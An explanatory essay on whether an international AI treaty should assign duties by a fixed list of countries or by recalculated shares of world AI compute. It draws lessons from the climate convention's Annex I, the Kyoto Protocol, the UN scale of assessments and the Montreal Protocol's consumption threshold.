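# Fixed country lists and recalculated compute shares in AI treaties

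## What is the difference between a fixed list and a recalculated share?

A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence could put heavier duties on the states that hold more of the hardware on which AI systems run. Its drafters could identify those states with a fixed list or a recalculated share. A fixed list names the states in the treaty or an annex and changes only by a new decision or amendment. Annex I of the 1992 climate convention is such a list. A recalculated share is a state's percentage of the world total of this hardware, which a treaty body recomputes on a set schedule and uses to set that state's duties.

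The two designs come apart when a state grows after it has signed. Take a country, call it C, with 1% of the world's AI computing power on the day of signature, too little to get it onto the list. Over the next few years its capacity grows tenfold while the world's doubles, so C now has 5%. Under the fixed list C owes what it owed before, possibly nothing, until the parties agree on a change. Under the recalculated share its duties go up at the next calculation, fivefold if they are proportional, and nobody has to reopen the treaty. (Whether C would have signed on those terms is another matter.)

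### Counting compute

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Training an AI model and running it for users both consist mostly of calculations that can be done in parallel, which AI chips do far more efficiently than ordinary processors. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a forecast of AI development, describes computing power as one of the key inputs to AI progress.

A compute stock is the total capacity of the AI chips installed at a given date, in one country or in the world. Since the chips differ a great deal, adding them up takes a common unit. The research institute Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which expresses any chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, takes one line:

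H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures reflect the chips' rated performance, so two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents may get rather different amounts of work out of their chips.

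In January 2026 the world total stood above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Running that much hardware takes more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total only approximates the compute stock. Epoch AI overcounts by including retired chips and delivered chips that are not yet running, and undercounts by leaving out the smaller manufacturers. Retirements probably matter little so far, because two years of recent shipments make up most of the stock.

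### Why compute, and why unequal duties

The main argument for basing a treaty on compute is that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how an agreement that caps training compute might be relaxed, and acknowledges that compute is a proxy for the danger. Governments could in principle restrict AI systems by what they can do, such as copying themselves without human help. But nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would hold up against parties trying to evade them, so Finke leans towards restrictions that are easier to verify.

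Compute is an imperfect proxy for AI capability because better algorithms and training data let developers do more with the same chips. A cap on compute would therefore slow progress without stopping it. This flaw seems less serious when compute is used to divide duties among states. If better methods spread everywhere at about the same speed, they raise the value of everyone's chips together, and the shares still rank the states correctly. But if one state keeps its best methods to itself, its share understates its position.

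In international law, the principle that all states share a duty but may owe different amounts is called common but differentiated responsibilities. The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development set out the principle in 1992, and the climate convention of the same year included it. The principle is based on how much a state has contributed to the problem and how much it can do about it.

A large compute stock could serve as a rough sign that a state hosts much of the activity a treaty covers and can afford to comply. But a data centre may be in one country, belong to a company from a second and serve a developer in a third. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Any treaty that counts compute by country therefore needs an attribution rule to decide whether a chip counts towards the state where it is located, its owner's state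 or its user's state.

### The share, with numbers

The formula itself is short:

a country's share = its compute stock ÷ the world's compute stock

Suppose the world consists of three countries, with C as before and stocks in H100-equivalents.

| | Stock at signature | Share | Stock some years later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000,000 | 80% | 16,000,000 | 80% |
| B | 1,900,000 | 19% | 3,000,000 | 15% |
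| C | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| World | 10,000,000 | 100% | 20,000,000 | 100% |

If the three split the cost of a $200 million inspectorate by share, C's bill rises from $2 million to $10 million, while A pays $160 million both times. B's bill falls from $38 million to $30 million, even though it added 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than C did, because the world's total compute grew faster than B's.

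B's share has fallen even though it has more hardware than before. That is fine for splitting the inspectorate's bill, because the total is already set and B now has a smaller part of what the inspectors look at. It might well be a fault for a duty that should follow danger, since B may be able to do more harm with the added hardware. Shares also don't reflect growth that all countries have in common. If A, B and C each had ten times as many chips, their percentages would not change. A treaty that uses shares therefore still has to fix the overall level of inspection or restraint by some other means.

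Epoch AI estimates on its *Geopolitics of AI* page that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Any sensible list or formula would include both countries. The choice between a fixed list and a recalculated share matters mainly for the states that divide the remaining 18% or so, because a few large data centres can change their rank.

### Four designs, from rigid to flexible

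The most rigid design is a closed list, which has no procedure for adding countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works this way in effect. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had built and exploded a device before 1 January 1967. India and Pakistan have tested weapons since then, but neither can join as a nuclear-weapon state. On a closed list, C stays outside with a 5% share and would even with 50%, unless the parties rewrote the treaty.

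A list open to amendment, such as Annex I, also names its states but includes a way to add or remove them. C's position now depends on politics, because someone has to propose the change, enough parties have to support it, and the treaty may require C's own agreement, which C has good reason to withhold.

Under a threshold rule, a state changes tiers when a measured quantity crosses a stated threshold. If the threshold is 3% of world compute, C enters the upper tier in the first year its measured share passes 3%. Drafters would have to choose between a percentage and an absolute amount, which have very different effects as world compute grows. General growth would push more and more states over a threshold of 500,000 H100-equivalents, including states whose share has not changed. With a 3% threshold, no more than 33 states can ever be in the upper tier at once. Under either kind of threshold,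 a state just below it owes much less than a state just above it.

The most flexible design is a continuous share, which has no tiers. A country's duty rises and falls with its percentage, as C's bill did. This avoids a sudden jump in duties at a threshold, but every error in the data changes what some country owes. In most of Epoch AI's confidence intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower. If national stocks were equally uncertain, C's million H100-equivalents could be anywhere from about 670,000 to 1.5 million, and its fair bill anywhere from about $7 million to $15 million. The 3% threshold would put C in the upper tier across that whole range. Under a threshold, data errors matter only for countries close to it. A fixed list has a considerable advantage here, since it needs no data once the parties have signed it.

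### Three questions that people run together

A treaty can settle separately which states it binds, how much each one owes, and when to revise those terms, but people arguing about lists and formulas tend to mix these questions up. A treaty could bind states A, B and C by name, divide the costs by share, and recalculate the shares every five years. It could also use a threshold to decide which states are in the upper tier and then give every state in that tier the same duties.

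The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that "who", "how much" and "when" are separate questions. Finke considers it relevant to AI because it restricted a technology by measured quantities, such as the displacement of warships. It also set different tonnages for five named navies. The amounts were numerical and unequal, as a formula might produce, but the treaty had no rule for recomputing them as the countries' industries grew. A compute share calculated once and printed in an annex would likewise resemble a formula but become outdated in the same way as a fixed list.

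Separating the questions also helps in answering objections. A government that fears its duties would change sharply from year to year is objecting to the timetable, and recalculating shares less often might satisfy it without changing the formula. The complaint that a newcomer like C has no duties is about membership, so improving how the listed states divide the costs won't resolve it.

### What the states would owe

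The duties most often in view are reporting, inspection, payments and limits on compute, and they do not all suit a percentage.

Recalculated shares suit payments best, because money can be divided in almost any proportion. They suit inspections fairly well, because a treaty body can send more teams, or send them more often, to countries with more chips. Reporting can hardly be divided, because a state either declares its data centres or does not. A treaty that uses shares also needs declarations from nearly every country, including those with few chips, because each share is a fraction of the world total. A treaty with a fixed list could exempt countries with few chips from reporting, but the treaty body would then not notice when one of them acquired many more.

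The cap that Finke has in mind applies to the computing power used to train an AI and is the same for every signatory, so it needs neither a list nor a share. A ceiling on each country's total stock of computing power is harder to set. It would have to differ between countries, because an equal ceiling would force A in the example to switch off most of its chips or refuse to sign. But if the ceilings followed current shares, each state would have an incentive to build as much as it could before the measurement, which is roughly the opposite of what the treaty is for.

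### Where the talks stand

Governments are not close to negotiating either a fixed list or a recalculated compute share. The autumn's diplomacy ran on three tracks, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026): coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's new universal processes, with the United States warning the Security Council against any drift "toward global governance". On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, covering human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention compute. No treaty assigns duties by compute, so evidence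 on how lists and formulas work over time has to come from treaties on other subjects.

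## How has the climate convention's fixed list aged?

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change is probably the best test so far of a fixed list in a treaty that nearly every country has joined. When the convention opened for signature in 1992, its Annex I named 35 countries and the European Economic Community. The annex now has 43 entries, and all the additions are small or medium-sized European states. China, which has never been on the list, went from about a ninth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to nearly a third over the same period.

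### How the negotiators drew it up

The climate convention (United Nations, 1992) has two lists at the back. Annex II originally listed the 24 countries that then belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, plus the European Economic Community. Annex I repeated those names and added eleven countries that were moving from central planning to a market economy, including Russia, Ukraine and Poland.

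The treaty contains no test for belonging to either list, such as a level of income or of emissions per person. OECD membership stood in for wealth and past pollution, and it was a rough stand-in even then. Turkey, a founding member, went onto both lists with emissions of 3.88 tonnes per person, against an Annex I average of 14.37. (Those are Turkey's own figures, from a request to leave the list that appears in UNFCCC's *Proposal from Turkey to amend the list of Parties* (2021). The convention's secretariat goes by the same initials as the convention.)

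All parties had to compile inventories of their emissions and run national climate programmes. Annex I states also had to adopt policies to limit emissions and report on them in detail, "with the aim of returning" to 1990 levels, though this was not a binding target. Their first reports were due within six months, while most other states had three years, or longer if the money to prepare a report came late. Annex II states had to pay for developing countries' reports and the agreed extra cost of their climate measures, and help them obtain technology. The former planned economies did not have to provide this money, and the treaty also allowed them some flexibility on emissions.

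In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol turned the convention's soft aim into numerical limits. Its Annex B limited each listed party's emissions for 2008 to 2012 to a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990: 92% for the European Community, 93% for the United States, 100% for Russia and 108% for Australia. Governments negotiated each percentage individually, but they took the list of parties from Annex I, leaving out only Belarus and Turkey because neither had yet joined the convention. Diplomats had compiled that list five years earlier for a mild reporting duty, and it now determined which countries had legally binding limits.

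Kyoto also relied on a share that nobody recalculated. UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* explains that the protocol could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including developed countries with at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia still had its 1990 weight in the formula, even though its economy and emissions had shrunk a great deal since then.

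### The routes for change

On paper, the convention was fairly open to revision. Article 4.2(f) required the Conference of the Parties, the yearly meeting of all member states, to review the lists by 31 December 1998 and consider amendments "with the approval of the Party concerned". Article 4.2(g) let any state outside Annex I volunteer for the Annex I duties on emissions by notifying the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary. Any party could also propose an amendment at any time.

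The amendment procedure is easier for an annex than for the rest of the treaty. In both cases the secretariat circulates the proposal six months ahead, and the parties try for consensus but can fall back on a three-fourths vote. An amendment to the body of the convention then needs formal acceptance by three fourths of the parties, and it binds only those that accept. But an amendment to an annex takes effect after six months for all parties except those that object in writing.

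The parties used this procedure once before the 1998 deadline. At Kyoto in December 1997 they added Croatia, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Slovenia, and replaced Czechoslovakia with the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The changes took effect on 13 August 1998 without objection, according to UNFCCC's *Review of information and possible decisions under Article 4.2(f) of the Convention* (1998). The secretariat noted that no other state had asked to join either list. The treaty sets no date for another review of the names.

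The review clause set a deadline but no criterion for changing the list. If an AI treaty used the same clause, country C from the earlier example could attend the review and refuse any change to its own status.

### The states that tried to move

Kazakhstan is the rare case of a state that wanted heavier duties. In April 1999 it proposed that the parties add its name to Annex I (UNFCCC 1999). The parties did not agree, so in March 2000 Kazakhstan notified the depositary that it would accept the Annex I duties on emissions. The enforcement branch of the UNFCCC compliance committee found that Kazakhstan became an Annex I party for the purposes of the Kyoto Protocol when the protocol took effect for it on 17 September 2009, though its name stayed off the convention's own list. It still had no emissions limit for 2008 to 2012, because the parties never adopted its proposed entry in Annex B (UNFCCC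 2013).

Belarus, by contrast, was on Annex I from the start, but it missed the Kyoto negotiations and asked for a limit afterwards. In 2006 the parties agreed to a limit of 92% of its 1990 emissions. Changing Annex B, however, is much harder than changing Annex I, because it requires the written consent of the state concerned and then formal acceptance by three fourths of the protocol's parties, according to the depositary's notice (United Nations, 2007). Too few parties accepted the amendment, so it never took effect. Both countries received limits in the Doha Amendment of 2012, which covered 2013 to 2020 but entered into force only on the last day of that period, 31 December 2020.

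Turkey spent far longer trying to get off the lists. Pakistan and Azerbaijan proposed in 1997 that the parties delete it from both Annex I and Annex II. Successive conference presidents and their deputies held consultations over the next three years without reaching a consensus, according to UNFCCC's *Proposal to amend the lists in Annexes I and II* (2001). In 2000 Turkey offered to stay on Annex I, with a footnote about its early stage of industrialisation, if it could leave Annex II and so have no duty to pay. The parties accepted most of this in 2001. Their decision, UNFCCC's *Amendment to the list in Annex II*, removed Turkey from Annex II and invited governments to recognise its "special circumstances". Turkey joined the convention in 2004.

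Decisions in 2010, 2011, 2012 and 2014 again recognised Turkey as a special case but did not bring it money from the Green Climate Fund, the convention's main channel of support for developing countries, according to *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, an account on the Turkish government's climate website. Turkey, which is still on Annex I, asked again in 2019 to leave it. It then withdrew the item, objecting to a condition that the parties conclude the matter during that conference, according to its statement in Yeşil Ekonomi's *Türkiye EK-1 listesinden çıkma talebini COP25 gündeminden çekti*. It submitted a full proposal in April 2021 but withdrew that too when the conference opened, according to the draft report of the meeting, UNFCCC (2021).

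Malta and Cyprus joined the list more easily. Both had been in the European Union since 2004 and already had duties under its climate laws, so adding them placed no new burden on anyone, which may be why it worked. Malta's listing took effect in 2010 and Cyprus's in 2013.

The states whose listing would have mattered more stayed off the lists. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, so both would have been on Annex I and Annex II if the drafters had applied the same test a few years later. Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates also stayed off, although several of them are richer per person than most of the listed countries. Under the convention, the other parties could not add any of these states without its consent.

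### How far the list has drifted

The Global Carbon Project, a network of researchers, publishes yearly national figures for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. Adding up the countries now on Annex I gives roughly these shares of the world total:

| | Annex I | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 66% | 11% |
| 2000 | 57% | 14% |
| 2010 | 43% | 26% |
| 2023 | 32% | 31% |

These figures leave out methane and deforestation, which the convention also covers, but they still show a clear decline in the share of emissions that the list captures. A treaty binding Annex I countries would have covered about two thirds of these emissions in 1990 and about one third in 2023. Annex I's own emissions fell by about a fifth over that period, but most of the change came from growth elsewhere.

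The list held up reasonably well for the first ten years. Annex I's share fell below half only in the mid-2000s, about when the Kyoto Protocol came into force. Negotiating and ratifying the protocol, which relied on the list, had taken up much of the list's useful life.

Turkey's 2021 request contains other evidence of the drift. Turkey was arguing its own case, but the facts are easy to check. Nine G20 members are outside Annex I, and so, according to the UNFCCC, were half of the ten largest emitters. Turkey also counted four countries that had joined the OECD since 1992 without joining Annex I. There are now six: Mexico, South Korea, Chile, Israel, Colombia and Costa Rica. The list therefore no longer matches emissions or the OECD membership roll from which the negotiators copied it.

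### Why so little moved

One explanation is procedure. In *The road less travelled*, Depledge (2009) attributed the mixed results of the attempts by Belarus, Kazakhstan and Turkey to onerous procedures, contentious politics and worries about environmental integrity. The environmental worry arose because emissions in the former Soviet states had collapsed along with their economies after 1990, so a limit near the 1990 level would have given a newcomer a large surplus of permits to sell under Kyoto's trading rules. Depledge still argued for looser rules on amending Annex B, to bring in new participants and narrow the gulf between the two groups.

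The procedural explanation fits Annex B much better than Annex I, where the obstacle was mostly political. Belarus had an agreed target for Annex B, but the three-fourths rule kept it from taking effect. Annex I has a rule that counts silence as acceptance, and six states joined it within about eight months of the decision to add them. Under the same rule, Turkey's request failed year after year because the parties sought consensus before acting and did not reach it. Kazakhstan's first proposal failed for the same reason.

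Depledge (2006), in *The Opposite of Learning*, described the wider condition as ossification, meaning that a regime can no longer take in new information or build trust among its negotiators. The causes included demanding decision rules, deliberate obstruction, the absence of the United States from Kyoto, and the way the regime had built the divide between North and South into its institutions. The annexes may therefore have helped create the blocs that later defended them, which is an awkward possibility for anyone drafting a list.

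Castro and Kammerer (2021) tested this idea in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*. Four coders worked through daily summaries of the climate talks between 1995 and 2013 and recorded each occasion on which one country or coalition supported or opposed another. In 1999, for instance, the European Union suggested that all countries should eventually limit their emissions, and China and India replied that the main responsibility lay with Annex I. The coders recorded China and India as opposing the EU and agreeing with each other. In total they recorded 62,097 interactions, about five sixths of them cooperative. Castro and Kammerer then used a statistical model to estimate whether two countries in the same group were more likely to cooperate, after allowing for their other characteristics, their ties and their past dealings with each other.

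They were more likely to cooperate, and the effect was stronger outside Annex I than inside. That is a little surprising, since the countries outside range from Singapore to Chad and have much less in common than the OECD members do. Castro and Kammerer considered two possible reasons. One was that years of meeting together had produced a shared identity, but then the effect should have grown over time, and the data did not support this. The results favoured the other explanation, that the countries were protecting a shared privilege, in which case the effect should have been strongest in debates about who must cut emissions.

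Any member that gave up its exemption from cuts made it harder for the rest to keep theirs, so the group treated a threat to any member's exemption as a threat to everyone's. Argentina faced this problem in 1998, when it announced that it wanted a voluntary emissions target. Kyoto had no provision for voluntary targets by states outside Annex I, and if Argentina had joined Annex I, it might have lost development aid and put pressure on its allies to follow.

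The study covers only what delegates said in open meetings, and its data begin after the annexes were in place, so there is no earlier period for comparison. The countries outside Annex I are also nearly the same as the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries that is decades older than the convention, so the lists cannot have created that bloc from nothing. More likely they gave it something valuable to defend. An AI treaty might start with weaker blocs, but states would have the same incentive to defend its list if staying off it spared them inspections or payments.

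The fixed list also reduced support for the treaty among the states on it. In July 1997 the US Senate passed a resolution 95 to 0 against joining any protocol that bound developed countries to cuts without also setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. A more flexible list would have removed one of the resolution's two conditions, but it might not have changed the outcome, because the Senate had other objections, chiefly the cost.

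### The case for leaving the list alone

Many governments regard the old list as fair. Ott, Obergassel and colleagues (2014), in *Climate policy*, describe the dispute at the 2014 Lima conference. Industrialised countries wanted to break down what negotiators called the "firewall" between the annexes, because many unlisted countries had become richer than listed ones and their emissions had grown fast. The "like-minded developing countries", a group that included China, India and Saudi Arabia, refused. They argued that the Annex I states had caused the problem, still had far more money to deal with it, and had mostly failed to keep their promises to cut their own emissions and support others.

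The table of yearly shares understates the argument from history. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so warming depends on all the emissions a country has produced, not only last year's. The United States is still well ahead of China on cumulative emissions from fossil fuels. A country's responsibility in this sense can't fall when its factories close, so a list that reflects it should change slowly. The convention's preamble follows the same reasoning. It says that developed countries produced the largest share of "historical and current" emissions and that developing countries' share will grow as they develop.

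The complaint about broken promises also has merit. A listed state that has not met its own commitments is in a weak position to ask others to join.

Still, the historical argument explains why Britain or Germany should stay on the list better than it explains why Qatar or South Korea should stay off. It also carries over poorly to compute. Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so a state that led in 2022 and then stopped buying would soon have little capacity left to inspect or restrain. (It might have gained lasting wealth or know-how from its lead, which could be a reason to charge it more, but that would need a different measure.)

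### Paris drops the list, and money brings it back

By 2014 the parties were looking for a way around the annexes. Brazil proposed a system of concentric circles. Annex I states would be at the centre, with absolute limits on emissions, and other states would be further out, with looser kinds of target depending on their responsibility and means. Industrialised countries would accept a reference to common but differentiated responsibilities only if it came with wording that made its interpretation "dynamic" or "evolutionary". The like-minded countries replied that this would rewrite the convention. In the Lima decision, the parties qualified the principle with "in light of different national circumstances", a phrase from a joint announcement by the United States and China. Ott and colleagues point out that the phrase could mean either that the annexes still counted or that they no longer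 did.

The 2015 Paris Agreement adopted that phrase but does not mention the annexes. Every party submits its own national emissions plan every five years. Developed countries "should" lead with absolute, economy-wide targets, and the agreement encourages the others to move towards such targets over time, but it does not list which countries count as developed. Castro and Kammerer call this self-differentiation and note that the old divide persisted in later talks.

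The Paris Agreement covered all states and let each decide how much to limit its emissions. This ended most of the dispute over membership, but it also meant giving up assigned amounts altogether. An AI treaty on this model could attract wide membership, but it would have no agreed way to tighten a state's limits as its compute grew.

Climate finance could not change in the same way, because some countries have to provide the money. The Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide climate finance and encourages others to do so voluntarily. At Lima, industrialised countries had already asked that all countries "in a position to do so" contribute, but the final decision only recognised "complementary support" from other parties. The dispute resumed at the Baku conference in November 2024, where the parties had to replace an earlier goal of $100 billion a year. The European Union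 and other donors wanted China and the Gulf states to contribute.

The parties agreed on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and called for finance from all public and private sources to reach $1.3 trillion. Developing countries may contribute but do not have to. China already gives climate finance to other countries, so the practical question was mainly whether it would accept an obligation to do so. Its dues to the regular UN budget, which are set by a formula, have risen steeply over the same years. The argument continued at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, which ended with few meaningful commitments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* puts much of the blame on the rich countries.

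### The largest name on the list is leaving

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump directed the United States to withdraw from the convention, as Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* reports. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 and remains a party until the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the depositary's record, United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). It has been outside the Paris Agreement since 27 January 2026 and could not rejoin without belonging to the convention, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) points out.

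No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The White House presented the US withdrawal as part of a broad retreat from international bodies, so there is little reason to blame the annexes for it. A recalculated share would not have kept the United States in either, since any state may leave on a year's notice. Annexes I and II will still list the United States unless the parties amend them, much as both listed Turkey for years before it joined. But the duties bind only parties, so from the end of February, 22 countries and the European Union will be obliged to pay under the convention.

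## How have treaties with recalculated shares or thresholds worked?

China has never been on Annex I, but its share of the United Nations' regular budget rose from 1.0% in 2000 to 20.0% for 2025 to 2027. The UN recalculates every member's share from national income every three years, and China's income had grown much faster than the world's. The other members did not have to show that China had become a developed country for its share to rise.

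Three other arrangements use a measured quantity to decide what a state owes or how much influence it has. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had a threshold for consumption per person. The International Maritime Organization bills its members mainly according to the shipping on their registers. The International Monetary Fund calculates a share for each member, but governments may ignore the result and mostly have.

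### The UN scale of assessments

The UN Charter requires members to pay the organisation's expenses in shares set by the General Assembly, which aims to base them on capacity to pay. The Committee on Contributions, a technical body of 18 members, prepares the figures. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) describes the full method.

The calculation starts with gross national income, the total income of a country's residents, in US dollars. UN statisticians run the whole calculation twice, once with income averaged over three years and once over six, and then average the two results. They use both periods because in 2000 some members wanted a short one and others a long one. For countries below the World Bank's high-income line, they also deduct an eighth of the country's foreign debt from each year's income, assuming that countries repay their debt over eight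 years.

The next step gives a discount to countries whose income per person is below a threshold, the world average, which was $11,897 over the three-year period and $11,473 over the six-year one. The discount is 80% of the country's percentage shortfall. If its income per person is a fifth of the world average, for example, the shortfall is 80% and the discount is 64%. Countries above the threshold cover the cost of the discounts in proportion to their income.

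The last steps apply limits that the Assembly has chosen. Every member pays at least 0.001%, which came to $31,509 in 2024. No least developed country pays more than 0.01%, and no member pays more than 22%. For five countries the steps look like this, in percent of the budget:

| | Share of world income | After debt relief | After low-income relief | After the floor and the cap for the poorest | Final rate |
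|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 22.000 |
| China | 18.448 | 18.354 | 19.319 | 19.374 | 20.004 |
| India | 3.153 | 3.112 | 1.052 | 1.055 | 1.106 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.967 | 0.979 | 1.158 | 1.162 | 1.217 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.456 | 0.461 | 0.546 | 0.548 | 0.574 |

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) made these rates binding in December 2024 and restates each element of the formula. India's rate is about a third of its share of world income, while the two Gulf states' rates are about a quarter higher than their shares.

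The 22% ceiling helps only the United States, and it came from bargaining. The US Congress had made the payment of more than $900 million in arrears conditional on a lower ceiling, and in December 2000 the Assembly agreed to lower it from 25%. An AI treaty could hardly copy this part of the formula. The United States has about 72% of AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, so if it paid 22% of the costs, the other states would have to pay 78% with 28% of the compute.

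### China's climb, and its side effects

The method has stayed the same since the scale for 2001 to 2003, so later changes in the rates mostly reflect changes in the data. Every second scale up to 2021, and the two since, gave these percentages:

| Scale | China | Saudi Arabia | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2003 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 2007–2009 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 2013–2015 | 5.1 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
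| 2019–2021 | 12.0 | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| 2022–2024 | 15.3 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| 2025–2027 | 20.0 | 1.22 | 0.57 |

China's latest rate increase was larger than its growth alone would explain. Its share of world income rose by about a tenth between the last two scales, but its rate rose by nearly a third. In the three-year calculation, China had crossed the low-income threshold, so it stopped receiving a discount and began to pay for other countries' discounts. In the six-year calculation, it was still below the threshold. Averaged over both periods, income per person was $11,683 in China and $11,685 in the world, so a difference of a few dollars had a large effect on what China owed. A country just above the threshold pays 13.6% extra at that step, while a country just below it pays nothing extra.

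Based on the 2024 budget, the increase cost China about $150 million a year. That is a small sum for a government of its size and far less than binding emission cuts might have cost it. China's acceptance of the UN scale is therefore good evidence of how states respond to a formula for sharing costs, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a formula for limits.

Because the rates must add up to 100%, a country's rate can also move in the opposite direction from its own figures. Canada's share of world income rose slightly between the last two scales, but its rate fell by 3%, largely because China had taken over part of the cost of relief. The UAE's rate fell by almost 10%.

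### Why the UN does not recalculate every year

The income data are already old when a scale takes effect. The scale for 2025 to 2027 uses incomes from 2017 to 2022, so in its last year even the newest figures are five years old. The data are also incomplete. By June 2024, only 104 of the 193 members had submitted their own income figures for 2022. The statisticians took most of the rest from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and estimated 36 themselves. The lag is tolerable for national income, but two years of chip shipments make up most of the world's compute stock, so compute shares calculated with the same lag would miss most of that stock.

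The committee first considered yearly recalculation in 1997 and has discussed it many times since. Supporters argue that rates would more closely follow members' capacity to pay, especially after a war or a natural disaster, and that members would face three smaller changes in their rates instead of one large one. Opponents reply that governments would find it harder to plan their budgets and that the Assembly would have to approve a scale every year. The committee does recalculate the figures between scales, and the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions, 85th session (2–20 June 2025)* (2025) includes an update for 2025, but the rates themselves stay fixed for three years.

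From 1986 the UN also limited how far a member's rate could move between scales. The limits were complex and distorted the results, so the Assembly phased them out, and they had no effect from 2001 onwards. The committee agreed again in 2024 that the method should not include them.

Other bodies also use the UN scale, so a change to it alters what countries pay them too. China's rate for UN peacekeeping, which includes a surcharge for permanent members of the Security Council, rose from 18.7% in 2024 to 23.8% in 2025, according to the United Nations table of peacekeeping rates. At the World Health Organization, the new scale raises China's share of members' dues from 15% to 20%, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

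A binding rate does not guarantee payment, though. At the end of May 2024, members owed the UN $4.4 billion. Under the Charter, a member loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears reach two years of dues, unless the Assembly makes an exception. Only Afghanistan and Venezuela had lost their votes when the committee met that June.

### The Montreal Protocol's 0.3 kilogram test

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It is the best precedent for a threshold rule, because states moved between tiers based on their own data.

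Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol allowed some states to delay their cuts by ten years. To qualify, a state had to be a developing country and consume less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the first group of controlled chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the harm it does to ozone. A state could qualify on the day it joined or at any later time until 1 January 1999. Qualifying states could also apply for money from the protocol's Multilateral Fund, and the others had to pay into it.

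Half of this test was a list, because in 1989 the parties named the states they would treat as developing countries, including South Korea, Singapore and all six Arab monarchies of the Gulf. In 1991 they asked a working group to write criteria for future cases, but a year later they accepted its advice to decide each application separately, without criteria. In the meantime they had accepted Turkey as a developing country, about a year before the climate negotiators put it on both of their lists of developed countries.

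The parties did use the numerical half of the test to sort the states on the list. In 1991 they provisionally placed Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and the UAE outside Article 5. Two years later, with more data, they recorded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/4* that Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, South Korea, Singapore and Cyprus consumed more than 0.3 kilograms per person and so did not qualify. Bahrain and Malta had reported less, so the parties moved them into Article 5, effective from 1991.

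That decision also allowed for further changes as new figures arrived. By 2016 Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were all Article 5 states, presumably because they had reported lower consumption before the cut-off date. South Korea and Singapore also became Article 5 states. The threshold thus moved states both into and out of Article 5 status, but for the rich states it mostly led to lighter duties. It was based on their use of a few chemicals, and there was no test for whether they were still developing.

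Counting consumption per person also made a large difference. The UAE, with about two million people in the early 1990s, crossed the threshold at roughly 600 tonnes a year. China, with more than a billion, could have consumed over 300,000 tonnes and kept its ten-year delay. A compute treaty with a threshold per person would likewise treat small Gulf states much more strictly than China or India.

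In 1994 the parties adopted rules for missing and revised data. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*, a state without complete data could hold Article 5 status for two years, with up to two more if it had asked for help producing the figures. A state could correct its figures for a past year, but the correction could not change its classification for that year. This last rule seems well worth copying because it removes much of the reward for finding a convenient error later.

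After 1 January 1999 no state could newly meet the consumption test, and Article 5 came to resemble a fixed list with a route for applications. The Ozone Secretariat's *Definitions and classification* collects the later decisions. Their titles show that Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan applied for developing-country status. As with Annex I, the states that left the list of developing countries did so by choice. Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia, which all joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013, asked to leave, but no Gulf state did, and neither did South Korea or Singapore.

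### Kigali returns to named groups

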